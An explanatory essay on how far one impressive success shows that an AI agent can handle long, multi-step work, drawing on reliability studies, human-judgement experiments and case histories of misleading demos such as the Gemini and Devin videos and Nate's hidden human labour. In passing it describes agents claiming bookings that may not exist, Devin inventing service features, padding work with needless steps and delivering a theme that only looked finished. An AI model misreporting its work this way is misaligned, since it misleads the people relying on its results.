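# Judging from an AI agent's impressive success whether it can do a long, multi-step task

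## What one success does and does not show

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take an action, reads the result, and then chooses its next action based on what it has read. The tools may be a web browser, a company's database or a programmer's command line. Firms now use agents to write software, answer customers and do office work, and many people first encounter one through a short, impressive success. Buyers and managers need to judge what that success shows about longer work. People tend to judge this too quickly, some concluding too much and others too little.

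Suppose an agent books business trips. An employee asks for two nights in Lisbon, with a flight that lands before noon and a hotel within walking distance of the client. The agent searches, rejects a flight with a tight connection, finds a hotel, enters the passenger's details and pays. Four minutes later a confirmation appears. After watching this, the head of the office proposes letting the agent handle all the company's travel for the next month.

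Each search, choice or payment in that episode is a step, meaning an action or subtask that the agent must get right, or repair, for the task to succeed. A run is the complete attempt, from the typed request to the final state of the airline's and hotel's records. Those records matter more than what the screen shows. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells people who test agents that a flight-booking transcript can end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

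An AI agent's model runs within a scaffold, the software that supplies tools, memory, retries and instructions. If the airline's site times out, the scaffold may determine whether the agent tries again or gives up, so the Lisbon booking is a success of the model and scaffold together. The research nonprofit METR publishes its measurements of agents in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which describes how staff choose a scaffold for each new model and adjust it to remove spurious failures before the real measurement starts.

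### Capability and reliability

Capability is what an agent can do in at least some attempts. The Lisbon trip demonstrates a capability, once somebody has checked the reservation. Reliability is how consistently the agent succeeds on repeated runs and under small changes, and how well it avoids severe failures. One run is very weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that books such trips correctly only half the time will still look perfect in half of single demonstrations.

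In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four parts. Consistency means that the agent gets the same result when a request is repeated. Robustness means that a reworded request or an unfamiliar date format doesn't make the agent perform worse. Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. Safety, which they define narrowly, means that failures stay small. An ordinary success rate captures none of this, and would count booking the wrong seat and buying a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city as one failure each.

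How much reliability the office needs depends on whether someone checks the work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. If the employee reads each itinerary before the agent pays, a bad one is a minor annoyance, but without that check the employee discovers the mistake at the airport.

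### Three meanings of "long"

Handling a month of company travel is longer than handling one trip in three ways, though a task can be longer in one of these ways without being longer in the others. It has more steps, say forty trips with thirty steps each. It would take a travel coordinator more working time, perhaps twenty hours. It also takes more elapsed time, most of which the agent would spend waiting for requests.

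Published claims about "long" tasks sometimes refer to how long the agent ran and sometimes to how long a skilled person would need. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic said in late 2025 that Claude could work on its own for more than 30 hours and build an entire workplace chat application. Those hours measure how long the agent kept going, not how much work a skilled person would have had to do to get the same result. METR's well-known time horizon uses human working time instead. It is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate, usually half. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions and often write in one go what a programmer would write in several passes. So a two-hour task may take an agent much less than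 two hours.

Many small jobs also don't add up to a long one. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each take one. Its typical multi-hour task looks more like debugging a complex system, where each fix uncovers a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. The company's travel is a mixture of the two. Forty unrelated bookings are one short task repeated forty times, but a shared budget, meetings that have to be rescheduled together and a refund still outstanding from the first week make the bookings parts of a longer task.

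### The inference and its four gaps

With A for the Lisbon trip and B for the month of travel, the head of the office is reasoning like this:

- The agent did A.
- A is hard.
- B is A, only longer.
- So the agent will do B.

One impressive success may not show that an AI agent can do a long, multi-step task. The argument that it does can fail at four points, even when everything on the screen was genuine. Few people spell this argument out, but it is a reasonable one to make, because it usually holds for people. A colleague who arranges one awkward trip well can usually arrange the next.

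**The success may have been selected.** An agent's success rate can vary widely across tasks of the same length. METR reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Without faking anything, a presenter could choose a task the agent always completes, or choose one it often fails and show the attempt that worked. The audience would see an equally clean success in either case.

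**A may not repeat.** Rabanser and colleagues tested this on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from early 2024 to mid-2026. The test tasks were 165 general-assistant problems that call for web browsing and file handling, and 26 simulated customer-service cases involving airline booking changes and refunds. Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. To score consistency, the researchers took the share *p* of runs that succeeded on each task, computed (2*p* − 1)², and averaged the result over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, because a company can plan around a predictable failure. Four successes in five score only 0.36, and a success rate of one half would score 0.

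Consistency was low for every model, including recent ones. Accuracy had risen over two years, but overall reliability had improved only slightly, and hardly at all on the general-assistant problems. In separate tests, most agents coped well with deliberately broken tools, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. This is a concern for the travel agent, since forty employees will phrase their requests differently.

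*New Paper* covers two narrow kinds of task, with one scaffold for each, and its scores depend on choices that other researchers might make differently. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, who led the study, also raise the more basic objection that if agents become accurate enough, perhaps nobody will care how their rare failures are distributed. They reply that unattended, high-stakes work would need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before that was true, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They call their findings tentative. The threshold seems right for an industrial plant, one of their examples, but too strict for hotel bookings that customers can cancel for free until the evening before.

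**B offers more chances to fail.** If the forty trips are independent and the agent gets 95% of them right, the company should expect about two bad bookings in the month, which an attentive person can fix. When steps are linked, one mistake can affect many later steps. If the agent records the wrong spending limit for a department in the first week, every later booking for that department can follow the recorded limit and still be wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says agents are harder to test than chatbots partly because they change the state of the world as they go, so mistakes can spread and compound. Even an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of getting a hundred steps all right, if failures are independent and nothing repairs them.

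**B may be a different or messier kind of work.** This gap is the easiest to miss because the phrase "A, only longer" assumes that B is the same kind of work as A. Booking the Lisbon trip was a self-contained job with a clear request and a result anyone could check. Running a month of travel means dealing with a director who changes her mind, two teams that want the same budget, and a hotel that refuses a refund. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes much workplace activity in a similar way, with tasks that connect to other tasks and involve other people, goals that shift along the way, and colleagues who may disagree at the end about whether the job went well.

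Most tests of agents leave these features out. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones: software scores every task automatically, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalise a mistake. The results are still informative about clean tasks, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that they reveal almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace much office work. But because of these differences, task length alone is not enough to forecast whether an agent could handle the company's travel. METR reports that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of software checking it automatically. Software can confirm that a reservation exists, but it is much less useful for judging whether a five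 o'clock departure was sensible for someone with a presentation at noon.

Records from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam, writing as a critic, examines figures that OpenAI and Google released in 2026 and finds 80% success on the companies' own tasks at lengths of about 16 minutes and nine minutes. The comparable length on METR's test tasks was four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a strong Anthropic model of early 2026. The comparison is rough because Naam adjusted the OpenAI number himself and acknowledges that a specialist may finish a task in a tenth of the time METR's measure assigns to it. The specialist's speed would explain much of the gap, but not all of it.

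METR has since added more open-ended work to its tests, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) includes the results. One task was to design a new test for AI systems. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress continued on tasks that software can check.

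### The opposite error

Suppose the head of the office agrees to use the agent, and in the first week it books a hotel in Portland, Maine, for a meeting in Portland, Oregon. Because the mistake was so easy to avoid, the office concludes that the agent is useless and switches it off. This is the same inference in reverse, since the office assumes that an agent that failed at something easy can't do anything harder.

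One blunder on an easy point doesn't show that an agent will fail at harder ones. The mistake may not repeat, and agents' abilities are uneven by human standards, so an agent can get something wrong that people find easy and still do well at something they find difficult. Sometimes the test is at fault. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline cases in the original customer-service test because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Anthropic also describes a flight-booking problem that Claude Opus 4.5 solved by finding a loophole in the airline's policy, though the test marked the solution as a failure.

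One severe failure, such as a charge to the wrong client's account, proves that the agent can make that mistake, while no single success proves that it can't. Such a failure is a good reason to stop letting the agent make payments unattended, but a poor reason to stop it from searching for flights.

People who study agents for a living also underestimate them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) found that by early March, her January forecasts about software work already looked much too conservative.

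As of late 2026, agents complete some tasks that take skilled people many hours. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Claude Mythos Preview finished some that would take a person roughly 16 hours, though measurements at that length are noisy. An agent may be able to run a month of company travel well, but the Lisbon trip isn't enough to show that this one can.

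### An order for checking

It makes sense to ask first who chose the demonstration task and how many attempts came before this one, since asking takes little effort. Next, the office can give the agent the Lisbon request several times, in different people's words, and check the reservations each time. Any estimate for the longer job needs the success rates from these runs, so there is little point in counting the steps of a month's travel, or asking which of them depend on earlier ones, until the runs are done. The kind of work comes last because it is the hardest to assess by reasoning alone. Rerunning the Lisbon trip will not test how the agent handles refund disputes or directors who change their minds, so the office will have to list such cases and try the agent on some of them.

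## How people generalize from what they have seen an AI do

The head of the office watched one booking and formed a view about a month of travel. Most people who use AI systems do something similar. They can't try a system on every task before deciding where to use it, so they see it succeed or fail at a few and guess about the rest. Since 2023, several research groups have run experiments on how people make these guesses. The systems in those experiments mostly answered single questions, and none was an agent working alone for many hours, so the results apply to the travel decision only by analogy.

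### What changes people's expectations

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect*, collected 18,972 guesses of this kind. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models, which cover academic and professional subjects and puzzles meant to be hard for AI.

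People usually didn't change their estimate. When the researchers paired questions at random, people mostly treated the answer to one as irrelevant to the other, so the researchers had to look for pairs likely to produce a revision. They then trained a small language model to predict when people would revise. For random pairs, it predicted a 46% chance of revision after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. It also predicted that a right answer to an easy question would have little effect on people's expectations for a hard one, while a wrong answer to the easy question would often change them.

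People generalize from one task to another based on how closely related the two seem, and they go wrong when tasks that look alike to a person are not alike for the model. For example, Llama-2 70B, a model Meta released in 2023, correctly worked out where one football player ended up after a series of position swaps. People who saw that answer raised their expectations for an almost identical puzzle, but the model failed it.

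Vafa and colleagues also scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. If *b* is a person's belief that the model will be right, a right answer scores *b* and a wrong answer scores α(1 − *b*), so a larger α gives more weight to people's doubts about wrong answers. An α of 1 corresponds to someone who will use the model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, and an α of 99 to someone who must be 99% sure it is right. GPT-4, the most capable model in the group, had the best score at an α of 1 and the worst at 99. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

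That conclusion is not well supported. At the 99% threshold, all eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392, and they were based on the trained model's estimates of what people would think. The calculation also adjusts for how many mistakes each model makes, so the scores suggest that people were slightly less suspicious of GPT-4 on the questions it got wrong, but they don't show that its users would run into more errors.

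### Judging difficulty by human standards

People may read a lot into the Lisbon booking partly because it looked hard. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) propose that people assume whatever is hard for a person is also hard for an AI system, a tendency they call human projection. In their account, people assume the system has a single level of ability in a field, and expect it to succeed more often when that ability is higher or the task is easier.

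On that view, success on a hard task is strong evidence of ability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an able worker completes 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, while a weak worker completes 80% and 10%. An employer who starts out thinking a new worker is equally likely to be either should think there is a 54% chance that the worker is able after seeing one easy task completed, and an 86% chance after seeing one hard task completed. An employer who decides that the worker is able will naturally expect the easier work to go well too.

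Generalizing from past performance works when judging people because the same tasks tend to be hard for all of them. To see what happens when difficulty doesn't follow this pattern, Dreyfuss and Raux gave the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions from an international school test. It got 82% right, against 67% for the average adult, and it failed about as often on questions people found easy as on questions they found hard. They then had 911 people predict how ChatGPT would do, and 222 others predict how a randomly chosen person would do.

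People expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and about 65% of the hardest, but it got roughly 80% right at every level of difficulty. How hard a question was for humans affected their predictions about ChatGPT half as strongly as their predictions about a person, so they allowed somewhat for the difference between ChatGPT and people, but not nearly enough.

In the next stage, participants learned whether ChatGPT had answered one question correctly and revised their estimate for another. A right answer raised the estimate more if the question was hard for people. By the researchers' estimate, the extra rise was about 13 percentage points when people's error rate was 80 percentage points higher on one question than on the other. A wrong answer lowered the estimate more if the question was easy, but that effect was about half as large. Participants revised their estimates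 only for hard questions, so the experiment didn't directly test the office head's inference from success on a hard task to success on routine work. The inflated predictions for easy questions suggest that people do make that inference.

ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and a current model would miss far fewer questions on a school test. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people use how hard a task is for humans to predict an AI system's performance, even where it predicts nothing. They don't claim that it never predicts performance. They cite researchers who found a similar mismatch when testing AI agents in 2024.

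The habit also affected whom people gave work to. In a separate experiment, 117 people made 60 choices between a human and an AI system, each time seeing whether their pick had solved the problem. On one colour of task, humans succeeded 78% of the time and the AI 66%. On the other, humans succeeded 23% of the time and the AI still 66%, so the best policy was to give the first colour to the human and the second to the AI. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chat partner, 34% of participants ended up giving it every task, but only 15% did so when the researchers presented it as a plain "black box". Dreyfuss and Raux chose the success rates to make this mistake likely, so the 34% figure is weak evidence of how common it is in offices. The experiment does show that dozens of rounds of feedback may not be enough to correct it.

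### One system, many tasks

The month of travel involves searching, negotiating, keeping a budget and writing to hotels. People readily expect a colleague to be good at some of these and poor at others, but they seem to expect this less of an AI system. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or a language model. The researchers chose models whose accuracy on each topic was close to that of the human partners.

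Participants who received no feedback thought, on average, that an AI partner had beaten them by 3.0 questions out of 12 and a human partner by 0.8. The others, who saw the real scores after every set, adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and then more slowly. At the end, they still rated a strong AI partner about 0.6 questions higher than an equally strong person.

The more relevant result for long tasks is that participants expected an AI partner's abilities across the four topics to rise and fall together much more than a person's, even though the true patterns were similar. They still noticed that an AI partner had strengths and weaknesses. Kelly and colleagues used a statistical model in which each score depends on the partner's ability in that topic minus the difficulty of the questions. When a weak AI partner disappointed participants in the first round,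 they lowered their estimates of its ability on every topic, including video games and mathematics, where they had been underestimating it.

Those were single trivia questions with models from before 2023. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested something closer to the office's situation, including a travel-planning task. Its 240 participants worked with one AI assistant on ten items each of grammar checking, planning a one-day itinerary and answering questions about pictures. For each item, they either accepted the assistant's answer or gave their own, and then saw the correct one. The researchers had scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

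Participants carried their beliefs about the assistant's accuracy from one task to the next. A participant who ended one task rating the assistant 10 points higher began the next with an estimate three to four points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as an error, which seems strict. If people don't know how a system's abilities are related, they have some reason to expect a system that is good with pictures to be good at travel too, and in real systems this is often true. Carry-over misled people in this experiment because the scripted accuracies were unrelated. Participants' beliefs about accuracy also strongly predicted whether they accepted the assistant's answers. People who have seen a system do one kind of work well can therefore end up handing it another kind before they have seen it do that work.

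### Early wins and early mistakes

If the travel agent's first five bookings go well and its next two go badly, a perfectly rational observer would form the same opinion as if the two bad bookings had come first, as long as the agent itself hadn't changed. Biswas and colleagues review earlier studies, some of which found that the first evidence counts most and others that the most recent does. They also cite work showing that first impressions affect how much people later rely on an AI system. An early success can therefore affect later judgement, but it doesn't always outweigh what follows.

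An early win could have a lasting effect if people revise their beliefs slowly. Suppose someone thinks an assistant is right 80% of the time, and holds that view as firmly as if it rested on ten earlier answers. One wrong answer should lower their estimate by 0.8/11, or about 7 percentage points. Participants in the three-task experiment typically changed their estimates by about half as much as this kind of calculation called for. An estimate set too high by a good demonstration would therefore take longer to correct than it should, as would one set too low. Biswas and colleagues placed the assistant's errors at random within each task, so they didn't directly compare early wins with late ones.

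Early successes can even help people judge a system. Kelly and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people with a positive first impression of a system later predicted its performance more accurately than people with a negative one. One possible reason is that people who give up on a system stop collecting evidence about it, as when an office stops using its AI travel agent after one bad booking.

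Biswas and colleagues write that a few visible errors can lower people's trust in an algorithm more than the evidence warrants, so that they avoid it even when it performs better than the alternative. Researchers call this excessive reaction algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst and colleagues described in 2015. Biswas and colleagues also cite a study in which poor results from one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

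This is hard to reconcile with the finding that people revise too slowly. Part of the explanation may be that some mistakes look much worse than others. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and childcare, by showing current and expecting parents real exchanges in which it had misunderstood the question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install a car seat and advice on baby food are both useless, but a person might plausibly make the first mistake. Of the 451 participants who saw understandable mistakes, 49% chose to receive a link to the chatbot afterwards, compared with 39% of the 454 who saw strange mistakes that other parents had rated just as useless.

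Few people in either group later used the chatbot, Dewey (3.3% in one and 1.3% in the other), so the difference in use comes from a small number of parents. The pattern still helps explain why an office might abandon an agent after it makes a booking for the wrong Portland, since a person who made that mistake would seem careless about everything. Most of Dewey's answers, however, were very useful.

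### Whether using AI corrects the belief

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, tested whether using AI every day makes people better at generalizing from what they have seen it do. They used small chores such as adding two numbers, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you note. They asked 600 people to predict how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and had another 1,001 people do the tasks, either with a chatbot or without one.

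| | Predicted time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Using the chatbot | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |

People estimated their own speed well but overestimated how much time the chatbot would save them. They expected to save about 56 seconds and saved about 7.5, a saving small enough to be due to chance. On the easier versions of the tasks, using the chatbot took 10 seconds longer than working alone. Participants spent more time writing their requests than waiting for and reading the replies, and people probably forget that writing time when they imagine the job.

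In a further experiment with 592 people, some had to use the chatbot for two tasks and others had to work alone. Everyone then chose whether to use it for two easy tasks. Those who had just used the chatbot chose it 44.5% of the time, against 27.7% for those who had worked alone, and they were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that people may have just carried on with what they had been doing. The timer was also hidden, so participants had only their own sense of how long each task took.

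Every task took less than five minutes, and using a chatbot may save hours on longer tasks even if it wastes time on 27 + 56. A trial that METR (2026) revisited in February provides better evidence about substantial work. Between February and June 2025, METR's researchers studied experienced programmers working on open-source projects and randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

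*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reports that the programmers whom AI slowed down had forecast a speed-up of more than 20%, and still believed after the trial that it had saved them time. They were specialists judging tools on familiar work, with far more at stake than someone answering trivia questions online. However, they were judging their own speed with AI help, not whether an agent could finish the job alone.

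The 19% slowdown from METR's first trial is not a reliable description of current tools. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers returned from the first trial and took an estimated 18% less time with AI, while the new recruits took an estimated 4% less. Both intervals run from a sizeable speed-up to a 9% slowdown. METR regards the results as unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One avoided submitting work that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimate, and that developers were probably working faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before.

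The developers seem to have had some idea of where AI tools would help, even if they were poor judges of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the second trial and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially.

Self-reports remain much more optimistic than these measurements. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked how much more valuable their work had become with AI. It asked about value because people who have AI may take on different tasks, not just do the old ones faster. The median answer, according to METR's *Featured Research*, was between 1.4 and 2 times, though METR sees reasons to doubt that the gain was so large. The survey doesn't contradict the trial, which measured time rather than value.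 But after the 2025 result, a manager who hears that the travel agent "saves everyone hours" has good reason to ask for a time log.

### Underrating progress while overrating reliability

People who follow AI closely can also expect too little of it, as Cotra did in her software forecasts. She was predicting what the best systems would soon be able to do, whereas the office head is predicting how often one existing system will do a job properly. The same person can be too pessimistic about the first and too optimistic about the second.

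In Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics experiment, the same people expected too little of ChatGPT on hard questions and too much on easy ones, because they assumed its performance would fall with difficulty as a person's does. Someone who assumes this will be surprised both when an agent completes a task that would take an expert all day and when it puts the wrong date on an invoice.

People could also make both errors because they revise their beliefs too slowly. When a technology is improving fast, slow revisers will underrate what it can now do. If a striking success has led them to trust a particular system, they will also be slow to notice that it fails one time in ten. Nobody has tested this explanation on agents, but it fits Rabanser and colleagues' finding that agents' accuracy has risen much faster than their reliability.

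In theory, a single company can make both errors in turn. Dreyfuss and Raux worked out how human projection would affect a firm as AI improved. They found that the firm would adopt AI too late and then use it for too much, including tasks that people still did better. Once it concluded that the AI was more able than its staff, it would expect the AI to be better at everything.

The second error may do more harm than the first. Qi and Wang built a mathematical model of a worker who decides how much of his limited time to spend on each project he works on with an AI system. In the model, a more capable system always raises total output if the worker judges it correctly, and still raises it, but more slowly, if he underrates it. If he overrates it, he cuts his own effort too much, and over some range a more capable system lowers their combined output. Qi and Wang have no data of their own on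 how often this happens. In the travel office, employees would stop checking their itineraries because the agent had improved, even though it still made enough mistakes that someone needed to check them.

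## Reading a demonstration

The head of the office watched the Lisbon booking as it happened, for a trip that an employee needed. Many buyers first see an agent in a promotional video or a sales presentation, where the seller controls what they see. People infer a lot from even a genuine success, so a buyer needs to know how the seller produced the one being shown.

### Five ways to mislead

A vendor might show the office a video of its agent making the same booking. The vendor may have staged it, for instance by running the agent on a copy of the airline's site with no sold-out fares, or by typing hints the viewer never sees. An editor may have cut a forty-minute run to four minutes. An employee off camera may have entered a passport number when the agent got stuck. Any of these would give the viewer a false idea of what happened during the run.

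A truthful video can mislead the office too. The vendor may have recorded ten attempts and published the only good one. Or it may have picked Lisbon because the route has many direct flights and the agent never gets it wrong. The viewer needs to know about the attempts and tasks that the vendor left out, and studying the footage for signs of trickery won't reveal them.

A demonstration can be staged with real footage. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's review of US fraud cases against technology companies, describes a promotional video in which a prototype truck from the manufacturer Nikola seemed to drive along a road. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US investment markets, the truck was rolling down a slope. Nikola paid $125 million to settle the wider case without admitting or denying the findings.

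### How selection flatters an agent

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which researchers call pass@k. If an agent books the Lisbon trip correctly only 20% of the time, a vendor who films ten attempts has about an 89% chance of recording at least one success. If the agent succeeds only 5% of the time, ten attempts give the vendor about a 40% chance, and fifty attempts, which take less than three and a half hours at four minutes each, give about a 92% chance.

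This kind of selection removes most of what a viewer could learn from the video. Suppose the office thinks an agent is equally likely to be a good one, which succeeds 90% of the time, or a poor one, which succeeds 20% of the time. If the agent succeeds on its first and only attempt, the chance that it is good rises from 50% to 82%. If the vendor filmed ten attempts and would have published any success, the chance rises only to 53%.

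The calculation assumes that the agent has the same chance of success on every attempt at one task. An agent might instead always succeed on one task in five and always fail on the rest. Filming ten attempts at one of the failing tasks would then never capture a success, but trying ten different tasks would give the vendor the same 89% chance of finding one to film. Real agents fall between these two cases, as GPT-5 did in METR's tests.

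A buyer who asks to see the demonstration again will often find out if the first success was luck, because an agent that succeeds 20% of the time will probably fail on the next attempt. But if the vendor chose a task that the agent always completes, it will pass every repeat. The buyer can only find that out by bringing their own task.

Someone making a video can also throw away the bad takes, which an office can't do with its bookings. If the agent has a 20% chance of booking each trip correctly, the company should expect about 32 bad bookings among the month's forty trips, some of them non-refundable.

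### Unseen hints and missing hours

In December 2023, Google released the video *Hands-on with Gemini*, in which its new Gemini model seemed to talk with someone about his drawings, hand gestures and cup tricks as he did them. In *How it's Made*, Chen (2023), a creative director at Google, describes some of the prompts behind the video, which consisted of still images and typed text.

The typed text gave Gemini a lot of help. When given only a picture of a fist, Gemini described a person knocking on a wooden door. It recognised rock, paper, scissors after Google's team showed it all three hand positions together and added, "Hint: it's a game." For a trick with a ball and three cups, the team numbered the cups and gave Gemini two example swaps, with the ball's position written after each. Gemini then correctly worked out a third swap from new images. Chen adds that it "won't always get this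 challenge right", and that it sometimes made mistakes when two empty cups were swapped.

Chen was open about all this, and the answers in the post are still impressive for 2023. But anyone who saw only the video could easily have thought that Gemini was following a moving scene without help. In the exchanges Chen describes, people had already chosen which images mattered and explained the problem. An agent on a long task has to do much of that itself. Suppose the travel agent can't reschedule two clashing meetings until someone tells it that they clash. A demonstration in which an employee has already told it so won't reveal the difficulty.

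A video of Devin, a programming agent, raised different problems. The start-up Cognition launched Devin in March 2024 as "the world's first fully autonomous AI software engineer". The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs* quotes, as one of the launch claims, that Devin "has even completed real jobs on Upwork", a website where clients hire freelancers. Cognition's video showed Devin working on one of these jobs, installing and running an existing machine-learning program.

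About a month later, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs published a detailed criticism of the video, as 80 Level reported in *First AI Software Engineer Creators Are Accused of Lying*. The client had asked for instructions on running the program on a rented server, but Devin wrote code. The program's documentation already had instructions for running it, which worked after a one-line change. Devin also fixed errors in files that weren't part of the original program, so the critic inferred that Devin had created them. The critic did the job in about half an hour, while the time stamps in Cognition's video ran over many hours and into the next day.

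The missing hours may be the least serious of these faults, since an agent that takes a day can still save money if people spend little time supervising it or checking its work. The apparent complexity of the work is more misleading for someone judging whether an agent can do longer tasks. The video showed Devin completing many items in a long plan. Much of this work was unnecessary, and some of it seems to have been Devin repairing its own mistakes, but it looked like progress on a difficult job. A long list of completed steps is therefore poor evidence that an agent can handle a long task, unless somebody checks that the task needed them.

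### From the video to ordinary work

Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) tried Devin on their own work at Answer.AI, a research company, and describe the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*. Their first task was to copy data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet. Devin read the documentation, guided Husain's team through the account settings and delivered a correctly formatted sheet in about an hour, with only a few minutes of work by people. Whitaker then used his phone to have Devin build a working tool for checking claims about the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn.

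After these two successes, the team tried Devin more widely and recorded 20 tasks in all.

| Kind of task | Succeeded | Failed | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a new project | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analysing existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing existing code | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The early successes were genuine, and nobody at Cognition had chosen the tasks, but those successes did not predict the rest of the month's results well. Husain and colleagues could find no pattern that predicted which tasks would work, and some tasks similar to the early successes failed. None of the nine tasks involving existing code succeeded, but this could be chance. If the three successes had fallen at random among the 20 tasks, they would have missed all nine about one time in seven.

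Several failures took up a lot of time. The team asked Devin to put multiple applications into a single deployment on Railway, a hosting service, without realising that Railway doesn't allow this. Devin spent more than a day trying, and invented Railway features. On another task, a team member worked through Devin's attempts for several hours, gave up and wrote the feature in about 90 minutes. Devin also produced a web page colour theme that had no effect, so the page showed the default colours. This failure would have looked like a success in a short video, because the page looked fine until someone tried to change the theme.

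The choice of tasks may have hurt Devin's results. At least six of the 14 failures involved nbdev or FastHTML, specialised programming tools that Answer.AI relies on, and Husain says Devin struggled with the company's tools even when the team gave it documentation and examples. A company that uses more common tools might have had better results. Still, most workplaces have unusual tools or habits, and a vendor's demonstration is unlikely to include them.

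*Testing Devin* (2024) describes a smaller trial with similar results. An engineer at Liquid AI, which develops AI models, gave Devin ten tasks on the company's chat application, at a total cost of $212. Devin fully completed only the simplest task and partly completed another.

In the two trials together, Devin completed four of 30 tasks, or 13%. Husain and colleagues recount that Cognition claimed a similar rate at launch, saying Devin could resolve 13.86% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test made from real faults and requests in public software projects. The close match is partly luck, since the tasks were different and Cognition had updated Devin in the meantime. Even so, the test score would have given a buyer a much better idea of what to expect in these trials than the video did. At the SWE-bench rate, someone who tried ten of the test's problems at random would have had about a 78%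 chance of finding at least one that Devin could solve.

### When people do the work

Hidden human help is harder to detect, because the customer may still get what the company promised. Nate sold a mobile app that was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any shopping website, choosing the right size and entering the address and payment details. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere placed nearly all the orders by hand during the company's first fundraising round, in 2019 and 2020.

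According to the SEC, one investor's employee made the checks a careful buyer might make. The employee bought something through Nate's app, and the purchase appeared to go through. When the employee asked how often a person had to step in, Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, replied in February 2020 that the automation succeeded between 93% and 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time for the customers and websites Nate was targeting. The SEC alleges that a Nate employee told Saniger in June 2021 that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

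The SEC also says that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure test purchases succeeded. It alleges that he gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so workers could quickly complete any orders those people placed later. If so, investors who tried the app on their own could not tell from a successful order whether it worked without human help.

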